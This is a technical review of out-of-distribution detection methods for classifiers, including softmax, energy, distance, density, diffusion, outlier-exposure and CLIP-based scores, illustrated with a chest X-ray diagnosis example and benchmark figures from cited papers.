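The ratio g is hard to estimate because it compares novel cases with familiar ones, and nobody knows the distribution of the novel ones in advance. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern found in 1 in 1,000 familiar cases. If most novel cases at one hospital are sarcoidosis patients, perhaps 1 in 100 of them has this pattern, so g is 10. If most novel cases at another hospital are hand X-rays uploaded by mistake, perhaps only 1 in 100,000 has it, so g is 0.01. With 98% confidence in the answer, the system should withhold its recommendation at the first hospital and give it at the second, even though the image, the classifier and the training data are identical.

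More training data would not resolve this, because familiar cases contain no information about which hospital this is. Franc and colleagues proved that, when there is more than one detector to choose from, no method that learns from familiar cases alone can guarantee a nearly optimal result for every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions, however many familiar cases it receives.

The theorem still allows detection if we assume something about the novel cases. Scoring a case purely by its rarity in the training data amounts to assuming that n(x) is the same everywhere, so that g is high wherever f is low. This would work for the hand X-ray, but it would also raise the score of the rare form of tuberculosis, even though it is familiar. It would fail on the artificial data above, where the novel cases lie close to where familiar ones are most common.

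Narasimhan and colleagues saw how much depends on such assumptions when they combined a classifier's confidence with a novelty score computed without any novel examples. The familiar images were everyday objects and animals. On novel photographs of house numbers, adding the score cut a joint measure of loss from 0.32 to 0.20. On images of textures, it raised the loss from 0.35 to 0.46, because the score tended to rate textures as more familiar than the familiar images. Adding a poor estimate of g can therefore be worse than using confidence alone.

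Developers can instead learn g from the unlabelled cases that a system receives in use, since some of these are novel. Franc and colleagues did so and obtained a loss of 6.4 on the ImageNet test, almost as good as with a clean set of novel photographs. However, half of their unlabelled photographs were novel, and these came from the same collection as the novel photographs in the test. A hospital would see a far smaller share of novel cases, and the cases it collects now would not include a disease that first appears next year.

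### Systems that rank options

Chow's rule also requires a system's confidence to reflect how often it is right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) examines this requirement for systems that rank options, such as films to watch or care pathways for a patient. When such a system withholds its ranking, it may show a default ranking or pass the case to a person.

According to the theorem, raising the confidence threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining recommendations if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the system is right more often than it is above the band. If half of the recommendations fall in a middle band and are 90% accurate, while the more confident half are 80% accurate, withholding the middle band lowers the overall accuracy from 85% to 80%. Doku acknowledges that this condition is straightforward, and the evidence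 about when real systems meet it is more useful.

One system assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways. It was right only 35% of the time overall, but it had no inversion zones. Across five bands of increasing confidence, its accuracy was 23%, 36%, 65%, 86% and 94%. This steady rise shows that withholding low-confidence recommendations improves accuracy, but not how many to withhold. If withholding is considered one-fifth as bad as an error, then under Chow's rule the system would give recommendations only in the top two bands, which contain 657 stays, less than 7% of the total.

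In a test on film ratings, the system's confidence came from the number of earlier ratings it had. For new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system withheld up to 25% of its predictions. When Doku instead trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 stars with 10% withheld, then rose to 1.035 with 25% withheld, which was worse than withholding nothing. Doku's explanation is that the number of ratings shows how much data the system has about a user or film, but not whether tastes have changed since.

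Updating the link between confidence and accuracy with more recent ratings did not help, but using a different measure of confidence did. When five versions of the model made separate predictions and the system withheld those on which they disagreed most, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 stars, with one small reversal along the way. The differences are small, and nearly all the evidence about changes over time comes from this one set of film ratings. Doku recommends looking for inversion zones in held-out data before a system goes into use, which is sensible and takes little effort. But held-out data from the same period as the training data cannot reveal an inversion that appears only after conditions change.

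## Scores computed from the classifier itself

The combined rule needs an estimate of g, which compares how common an input is among novel cases with how common it is among familiar ones. Using the classifier itself to estimate g takes the least extra computation, because it has already computed probabilities, logits and features for the case. Developers can add most of the scores below to a finished classifier without retraining it. Many papers define these scores so that higher means more familiar, but the formulas here reverse the sign where necessary so that higher always means more novel.

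### Softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

The simplest score uses the classifier's highest probability:

novelty = 1 − max p

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". (The 2017 date given earlier is for the conference version.) Hendrycks and Gimpel did not trust the percentages themselves. A network they trained on handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average top probability of 91%. But it usually gave real digits an even higher one, so when a noise image was paired with a real digit, the noise got the higher novelty score 90% of the time. A score only has to rank cases correctly, which it can do even if the percentages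 are much too high.

The order goes wrong more often when a classifier has many similar classes. ImageNet has 1,000, including some that look very much alike. A familiar photograph may split its probability among several of them, and its low top probability then makes it look novel. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore used the highest raw logit instead:

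novelty = −max l

A second class with a high logit lowers the top probability but not the top logit. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, using the top logit as the score instead of the top probability raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. It made almost no difference with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The gain also depended on the novel images. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 for photographs of 69 other kinds of scene.

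Energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

E = −log(e^l₁ + e^l₂ + … + e^l_K)

Softmax divides by the sum in brackets, which is 65.7 for the sarcoidosis patient. Energy therefore keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Suppose a patient with typical tuberculosis has logits of 9, 7, 6 and 5, each 5 higher than the sarcoidosis patient's. The sum is e⁹ + e⁷ + e⁶ + e⁵ = 9,752, and its natural logarithm is 9.19.

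| | Typical tuberculosis | Sarcoidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9, 7, 6, 5 | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| Top probability | 83% | 83% |
| 1 − max p | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| −max l | −9 | −4 |
| Energy | −9.19 | −4.19 |

Both patients have the same softmax score, but the sarcoidosis patient is more novel according to the other two scores. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair in real data. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 100% confidence to a familiar photograph and 99% to a photograph of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively. Across six collections of novel images, switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. AUROC improved by only one percentage point on average and got worse on two of the six collections.

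Novel cases do not necessarily have lower logits. The training loss depends on the probability the classifier gives to the right answer, and adding 5 to every logit does not change that probability. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar cases anyway, because it raises the logit of the correct class. That is plausible, but the level of the logits is still a by-product of training. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes also have systematically higher logits than others on familiar data, so a low energy may reflect the class of the image more than its familiarity. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit on familiar cases before computing the energy.

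Energy also ranks ambiguous cases differently from the softmax score. An X-ray with logits of 4, 4, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 49%, so the softmax score ranks it as much more novel than an X-ray with logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, whose top probability is 95%. Energy ranks the ambiguous X-ray as less novel, at −4.71 compared with −4.05 for the clear one, because the second high logit adds to the sum.

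### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several classifiers and check whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a method that uses five networks by default and averages their probabilities. Each network learns from the full training set, but starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar cases, but does much less to make them agree on cases unlike any in the training set.

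To measure disagreement, we need a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The usual one is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two answers. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Suppose two networks each assign an X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia and a 50% probability of lung cancer. The average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one network instead gives pneumonia 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

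The subtracted part is called aleatoric uncertainty and comes from the case being ambiguous. The rest, epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data to settle which network is right. Ensembles are attractive for novelty detection because this split lets a familiar but ambiguous X-ray get a score of 0.

Five networks take about five times as much computing as one. An ensemble can use less by sharing one network's features and varying only the last layer, but it then depends on how good those features are. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) compared an ordinary network with networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image. The networks trained this way were less accurate on ordinary images, and an ensemble built on their features had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.92 for far novelty, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary network.

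### Distance from the training cases

The features themselves can show that a case is unusual. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far a case's features f are from the nearest class:

novelty = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The result is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is large when a case deviates from the class average more than familiar cases usually do in that direction.

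If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, a case that differs from the class average by 3 in the first feature scores (3/3)² = 1. A case that differs by 2 in the second feature scores (2/0.5)² = 16, even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

This score is best suited to classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues note that such a model produces class probabilities of the same form as softmax, which makes the assumption natural but does not prove it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel images, their score had an FPR95 of 45%, compared with 68% for softmax. Two additions reduced it to 4%. One slightly alters the image to bring it closer to its nearest class, and the other combines distances from several layers.

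Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption and found that the features of the classes did not satisfy it. Their own score makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It first divides each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts, and then measures the distance to the k-th nearest training case:

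novelty = ‖z − z₍k₎‖, where z = f / ‖f‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A large k prevents one odd training image from making a novel case look familiar, but it can also make rare familiar cases look novel. If the training data contain only a handful of X-rays with an unusual form of tuberculosis, the 50th nearest neighbour of a new one must be some other kind of X-ray, so the score may be high.

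The nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29% over five novel image collections, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, with an FPR95 of 9% against 28%, but worse on photographs of places, with 84% against 48%. Changing how the network was trained made more difference than the choice of score. When the training method pulled images of the same class together in feature space, the nearest-neighbour score's average FPR95 fell to 11%.

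### ViM and the Vendi novelty score

Logits and features contain different information. The CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues used computes ten logits from 512 features, so the features can change in many ways that leave all ten logits unchanged. A distance between features may detect such a change, but it usually ignores how strongly the features indicate a particular class. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines information from the logits and the features.

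Their method first finds the directions in which the features of the training cases vary most. It then measures the residual, which is the length of the part of a new case's feature vector that lies outside those directions. Multiplying the residual by a constant gives a "virtual logit" v. The constant makes v as large, on average over training cases, as the highest real logit. Finally, the method applies softmax to the real logits and v together:

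novelty = e^v / (e^v + e^l₁ + … + e^l_K)

This adds the "none of these" answer that ordinary softmax lacks. Suppose v is 8 for the patient with typical tuberculosis and 10 for the sarcoidosis patient, whose features fit the usual directions less well. The score is 2,981 / (2,981 + 9,752) = 23% for the first patient and 22,026 / (22,026 + 66) = 99.7% for the second. Wang and colleagues show that this score ranks cases in the same order as v + E, so using it amounts to adding a scaled residual to the energy. The average AUROC over four collections of novel images was 0.91 with one large ImageNet network, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier score.

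A more recent score is based on diversity. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask how much more varied a class would become if the new case joined it. They measure variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of case in a set. One version is V = 1 / Σλ², where each λ is the share of the cases' features that lies along one of several perpendicular directions, and the shares add up to 1. The novelty of a case relative to a class c is then:

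Δ_c = log V(class with the new case) − log V(class without it)

If nine training X-rays have identical features, one direction has a share of 1, so V = 1. A tenth X-ray with the same features leaves V at 1, so Δ is 0. If the tenth X-ray's features instead point in a perpendicular direction, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, V rises to 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22, and Δ is 0.20.

The full score sums Δ over the most probable classes, giving more weight to the more probable ones, so it also combines features and logits. In some settings it subtracts a similar figure for the training set as a whole. Approximating V with only the strongest direction in each class saves time.

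On ImageNet, this score had an average FPR95 of 39% across three networks and five novel collections, compared with 45% for the next best, an improved Mahalanobis score, and 60% for the softmax score. It worked equally well when the team computed it from 1% of the training images. But it has three settings to tune, and the team chose them using images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not resemble the novel cases a system meets in use.

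### Label uncertainty and unusual features

Li and colleagues argue that such refinements cannot fix the underlying problem, which is that neither kind of score measures novelty. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unlike those of the training cases. When a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, the training does not require it to learn what would distinguish them from everything else.

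Their clearest example is a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which was right on 95% of familiar images. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network that had to separate many animals would probably have learned more useful features, but a classifier with four chest diagnoses is closer to this network than to one trained on ImageNet.

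To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on both familiar and novel features from four ImageNet networks. The oracle therefore had information that a real detector would lack, yet it could not completely separate the two groups on difficult novel collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any score based on those features. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can only have a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can have curved ones and so could in principle do better.

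Regardless of that point, the team also found that keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a given novel collection raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The networks had therefore learned useful features, but the ordinary score mixed them with irrelevant ones. Choosing those directions required examples of the novel cases, and directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on two others.

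Even the best way to measure distance seems to depend on the novel cases. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance worked better than ordinary distance in a test with CIFAR-10. In a test with ImageNet, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model steadily got worse at describing the familiar features but better at detecting novel images.

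The team tested logit scores on 14 networks trained on or adapted to ImageNet, using three collections of novel images. The average FPR95 was above 60% for the softmax score, maximum logit, energy and entropy, so most novel images were accepted as familiar. All four scores did especially badly on images of striped textures, where they were close to guessing. Valdenegro-Toro shows the same overlap between scores for familiar and novel images on a small scale. A network trained on handwritten digits made very uncertain predictions for some digits and very confident ones for some pictures of clothing.

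One of the team's other tests is less convincing. They took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentences from image captions. Every score had an FPR95 of at least 95%. But the same three answers still apply to captions, so this is covariate shift. Under the mainstream convention, the system should answer if it can handle such sentences.

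Combining scores did not reliably help. Adding the softmax score to Mahalanobis distance improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. ViM did not consistently beat the simple scores either. If the network computes the same features for a dog as for a cat, it also computes the same logits, because the logits are calculated from the features, so adding two scores cannot separate the two animals.

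Their objection to ensembles is more theoretical. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data, so it should shrink as the training set grows. With unlimited familiar data it would disappear, but novel cases would still exist. To illustrate this, the team fitted a last layer on features from an ImageNet network to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and estimated the range of weights compatible with the data. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, until it was nearly the same as with a single set of weights.

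The experiment shows that lower epistemic uncertainty need not mean less novelty. It is weaker evidence about ensembles of whole networks, whose features also differ, because it used a single set of features and varied only the last layer. Unlimited familiar data would settle what flexible networks should answer on familiar cases, but networks that agree on all of those could still disagree about a novel one, which this experiment could not show.

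### How much the argument rules out

A score that doesn't measure novelty itself can still be useful if what it measures usually accompanies novelty, as it often does for far novelty. In Pasarkar and Dieng's ImageNet tests, the softmax score had an FPR95 of 41% on nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, and the Vendi novelty score had 13%. On SSB-Hard, a collection of near-novel images, the figures were 81% and 76%. A hospital could therefore reasonably expect such a score to catch many wrongly uploaded images, but far fewer cases of an unseen lung disease.

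A score may also catch mistakes on familiar cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared familiar images that a network had misclassified with those it had classified correctly. The misclassified image had the higher softmax score in 97% of pairs for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for a similar collection with 100 classes. A high score for a familiar X-ray that is equally likely to show pneumonia or lung cancer counts as a false alarm in a test of novelty detection, but Chow's rule would still withhold the recommendation.

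This defence works better for softmax than for energy, which scored the ambiguous X-ray in the earlier example as the more familiar one. It also answers only part of the criticism, because when a classifier confidently labels a dog as a cat, the softmax score doesn't show that the input is novel or that the label is wrong.

Some poor results come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "novel" set included a class from the training data. The AUROC was 0.326, meaning that the supposedly novel images were usually scored as more familiar than the familiar ones. Correcting the mistake raised it to 0.911. The paper still supports the main argument of Li and colleagues, whose work it describes as concurrent and complementary. On other data, it found a similar gap between detectors that had learned from novel examples and those that had not.

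Larger networks with broader pretraining do better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their smallest network, ResNet-18, had a softmax FPR95 of 83% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the training set. The largest version of DINOv2, pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, had an FPR95 of 56%. A network trained on more kinds of images has probably learned more of the features that distinguish a novel case. However, some of the improvement in such comparisons may be misleading. In their wider comparison of 54 networks, several of the best had been pretrained on the larger collection that the ImageNet-OOD photographs came from, so those images were not really new to them.

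Scale has not solved the problem since then either. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 scores on novel images found in ImageNet's own validation set. The FPR95 was above 50% for every combination of score and ImageNet classifier, including those with DINOv3-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. The best score for that network came from the Mahalanobis family, but it beat the runner-up by only 2.8 percentage points.

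## Detectors that use density models, sample outliers or pretrained models

When a classifier's features do not distinguish a novel case from a familiar one, developers can model the distribution of the inputs directly, train the classifier on examples from outside its task, or start from a network pretrained on a much wider range of images.

### Scoring an image by its density

A density model estimates f(x), the density of familiar cases. For the chest X-ray classifier, developers would train a second network on the same X-rays without their labels. An input with a low density then gets a high score:

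novelty = −log f(x)

The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested it on modern image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured −log f(x) in bits and divided it by 3,072, the number of values in each image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39, so contrary to the researchers' expectations, the score ranked the house numbers as more familiar. Two other types of density model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Images of a single colour had the lowest score of all, at 0.59.

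Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have about the same average but vary less. The same thing can happen when each case is a single number. Suppose familiar cases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and novel cases follow one with the same mean but half the standard deviation. The novel cases then tend to lie closer to 0, where familiar cases are most common, so even an exact density model has an AUROC of only 0.30, which is worse than guessing. In line with this explanation, reducing the variation in images' pixels by making the images greyer raised their density.

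*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) instead attributes the problem mainly to imperfect training, and reports that it was less severe in more flexible density models. That may be right about house numbers, since a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would presumably give them almost no density. But in the bell-curve example the problem occurs even with a perfect model, so better training cannot fully solve it.

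### Why density does not give the ratio

The combined rule for withholding requires the ratio g(x) = n(x)/f(x), where n(x) is the density of novel cases and f(x) is the density of familiar cases. In an example from Li and colleagues, both densities are normal with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for familiar cases and 2 for novel cases, so g(x) = e^(2x − 2).

| x | f(x) | n(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
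| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |

An exact density model gives the cases at −2 and 2 the same novelty score, because both are equally rare among familiar cases. But the odds that a case is novel are about 3,000 times higher at 2 than at −2. The density score has an AUROC of 0.86, while a score that rises with x has an AUROC of 0.92, the highest any score can reach on these cases.

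A worse density model can even be a better detector. If the model wrongly places the centre of the familiar cases at −1, its AUROC rises to 0.92, because cases on the right look rarer than they are. Li and colleagues point out that the ideal centre for detection is infinitely far to the left, where the model describes the familiar cases as badly as possible. But choosing an error that helps requires knowing where the novel cases are, because if they were centred at −2 instead of 2, the model centred at −1 would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

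Density also depends on how a hospital records its cases. Suppose the diameters of lung nodules in the training data are spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres, so that every diameter has the same density. If the hospital records volumes instead, the density at the largest nodule is a ninth of that at the smallest, and large nodules look rare. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a reversible change of this kind can give all cases the same density or rank them in any order by density. Nobody would choose such extreme coordinates for a real detector, but there is no particular reason to think that pixel values are the right ones either. The ratio g avoids the problem because changing the coordinates multiplies n(x) and f(x) by the same factor.

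A density model may also capture distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model would rate any dog as far more novel than any cat. Those ratings would not help someone who wants to detect other animals.

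In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) describe the hidden assumption in another way, by proving that a density score ranks cases in the same order as an ideal classifier that separates familiar cases from uniform random noise. For images, this noise looks like television static, and a network can learn to tell chest X-rays from static without learning anything about how sarcoidosis differs from tuberculosis.

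One response is to check whether a case's density is typical, not whether it is high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) develops this idea. For a single case, the score is:

novelty = |−log f(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log f(x) over familiar cases. The house numbers, at 2.39 bits, would now get a high score because they are too far below the usual 3.46. The method succeeded on many of the pairs of image collections that had defeated plain density, but its results varied drastically between density models.

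Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. If familiar cases each consist of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from N(0,1), nearly all of them have a vector length close to √3,072, or about 55. A case consisting only of zeros has a length of 0, which is extremely unusual, but the average of its numbers is also 0, which is the expected average for a familiar case.

### Rebuilding an image or adding noise to it

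An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x̂:

novelty = ‖x − x̂‖²

Developers hope that a network trained only on familiar images will rebuild novel ones badly. Diffusion models allow a similar test. They learn to remove noise from images, so developers can add noise to a new image, let the model remove it and compare the result with the original.

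Both tests fail if the model rebuilds a novel image well. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet could often restore noisy pictures of textures, though it had never been trained on textures. A score based on the model's error in removing noise failed badly on textures but did reasonably well on nature photographs. Similarly, a model that has learned to rebuild ribs, edges and shadows may also rebuild an X-ray that shows sarcoidosis well.

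*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect novel cases without rebuilding the image. The method moves the image towards pure noise in five steps and records the diffusion model's estimate of the noise at each step. The score combines the size of these estimates with how quickly they change from step to step. A case counts as novel if its score is unusual compared with the scores of familiar images kept out of training. The method took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a diffusion model that rebuilds the image.

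They compared the method with others on six collections of medical images. Near-novel cases came from classes left out of training, and far-novel ones came from the other collections. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Density (Glow) | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Typicality | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Five steps towards noise | 0.83 | 0.94 |

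The typicality score here is a variant based on how steeply the log-density changes around the image. Plain density did worse than guessing on far novelty, so the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found also affects medical images. The new score was the best on average, but its AUROC for near novelty ranged from 0.65 to 0.92 across the six collections.

The figures in the bottom row come from diffusion models trained on one large medical collection and reused for the other collections. For images of blood cells, a model trained on tissue slides had an AUROC of 0.90 for near novelty, compared with 0.89 for a model trained on blood cells and 0.60 for one trained on ImageNet. The diffusion model therefore needed training on related images, but not on the familiar cases themselves.

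### Training on sample outliers

To estimate the ratio g, developers need examples from a second distribution. They can collect images from outside the task and train a classifier to separate them from familiar cases. Here, "outliers" refers only to these training examples.

With equal numbers of familiar cases and chosen outliers, a probability p that a case is an outlier corresponds to a ratio of p/(1 − p). *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) recommends estimating the ratio this way because it needs much less computing than training a separate density model for each group. However, this ratio compares familiar cases with the chosen outliers, which may differ from the novel cases a hospital will meet.

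**Outlier exposure** builds the outliers into the training of the classifier itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual loss:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) over familiar cases + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) over outliers

The first term is smaller when the classifier gives the correct answer y a higher probability. The second is smallest when the classifier gives all K answers the same probability on an outlier x′. The weight λ was 0.5 in their image experiments. If the classifier gives an outlier the same percentages as the sarcoidosis patient (83, 11, 4 and 2), the outlier's part of the second term is 2.4. If each answer got 25%, that part would be 1.4, so training pushes the percentages towards equality. After training, the novelty score is still 1 − max p.

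Using outliers from a huge collection of web images raised the average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.73 to 0.88 for one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The novel test images came from different sources than the outliers. Variety among the outliers seems to matter, because a classifier trained with noise-distorted images as outliers memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

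Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out that a classifier trained ideally with this method averages its ordinary probabilities with equal ones, weighting the equal ones by the chance that the case is an outlier. With four possible diagnoses and a 50% chance that the case is an outlier, an 83% probability of tuberculosis becomes 0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 25% = 54%. The score therefore reflects both reasons for withholding, a doubtful answer and a novel case, but does not weight them by a hospital's own losses.

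**An extra class** is the more direct option. Developers add a (K + 1)th class, "none of these", and give the outliers that label in training. The novelty score can be either the probability of the extra class or 1 minus the highest probability among the known classes. The second score is also high when the classifier splits most of the probability between two known classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-10, using OpenImages, a varied collection of photographs, as the outliers. The table gives the FPR95 for house numbers (far novelty) and CIFAR-100 (near novelty).

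| Training and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, top probability | 48% | 60% |
| Outlier exposure, top probability | 10% | 54% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 2% | 72% |
| Extra class, top probability of a known class | 8% | 55% |

Training on outliers nearly solved the problem of detecting house numbers when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, but it barely helped with detecting CIFAR-100. The extra class's probability was the best score for house numbers but did worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 was novel, outlier exposure raised the FPR95 from 81% to 85%.

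Li and colleagues tested the extra class in a much smaller experiment. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A developer would normally use far more than two kinds of outlier, so the test exaggerates the problem. But the CIFAR-100 results suggest that even a large and varied collection does not remove it. For the X-ray classifier, X-rays of other lung diseases would be much better outliers than photographs of everyday objects.

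Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. They tested both under covariate shift, using photographs of the same classes from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with added blur, snow, fog and other distortions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10%. It improved the detection of most novel collections, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

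Lower confidence alone would not reduce accuracy, which depends only on which answer ranks first. In the ideal case that Bitterwolf and colleagues describe, mixing equal probabilities into the network's output leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from how real networks learn, and it may depend on the outliers and the training recipe. Li and colleagues also saw a significant loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy with outlier exposure and 95.2% without. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test covariate shift, so their result does not show that a network would still classify a pneumonia X-ray from a new scanner correctly.

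### Comparing an image with a list of names

A detector doesn't need collected outlier images if it uses a pretrained network that can compare an image with words. CLIP, the best-known network of this kind, has one part that turns images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. It was trained on captioned images to give each image a list close to its caption's. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the class name whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. Cosine similarity is higher when two lists point more nearly in the same direction. This method requires no training on the classes themselves.

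Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add a long list of other names. Their method, NegLabel, works as follows:

1. CLIP converts the names of the known classes into lists of numbers.
2. It does the same for tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large dictionary database.
3. NegLabel compares each dictionary word with the known classes and keeps the 10,000 words that are least like them.
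4. CLIP converts the new image and measures its similarity to every known name and every other name.
5. NegLabel calculates what share of the total similarity belongs to the other names.

The formula for the last step is:

novelty = Σ_other e^(s/0.01) / (Σ_known e^(s/0.01) + Σ_other e^(s/0.01))

Here, s is the similarity between the image and a name. Dividing by 0.01 matters because CLIP's similarities lie close together, typically around 0.3 for a matching name and 0.1 for a wrong one. Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog", the only other name is "aeroplane", and a photograph of an aeroplane has similarities of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.30. The novelty score would be 1.35 / (1.20 + 1.20 + 1.35) = 36% without the division, but is above 99.99% with it.

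NegLabel splits the 10,000 names into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores, so that one accidental match between a familiar image and an unrelated word has less influence. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known names, its average FPR95 over four novel collections was 25%, compared with 44% for a method that uses only the known names. NegLabel's FPR95 was 2% for nature photographs but 44% for textures. Its average fell from 36% with 1,000 names to 25% with 10,000, then rose to 32% with 50,000, because a longer list includes more words that resemble the known classes.

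Dropping those words protects familiar images, but it may also remove the names of near-novel cases, such as "wolf" when "dog" is familiar or "sarcoidosis" when "tuberculosis" is. Other words can still help. When Jiang and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and ten others as novel, the additional names reduced the FPR95 from 60% to 40%.

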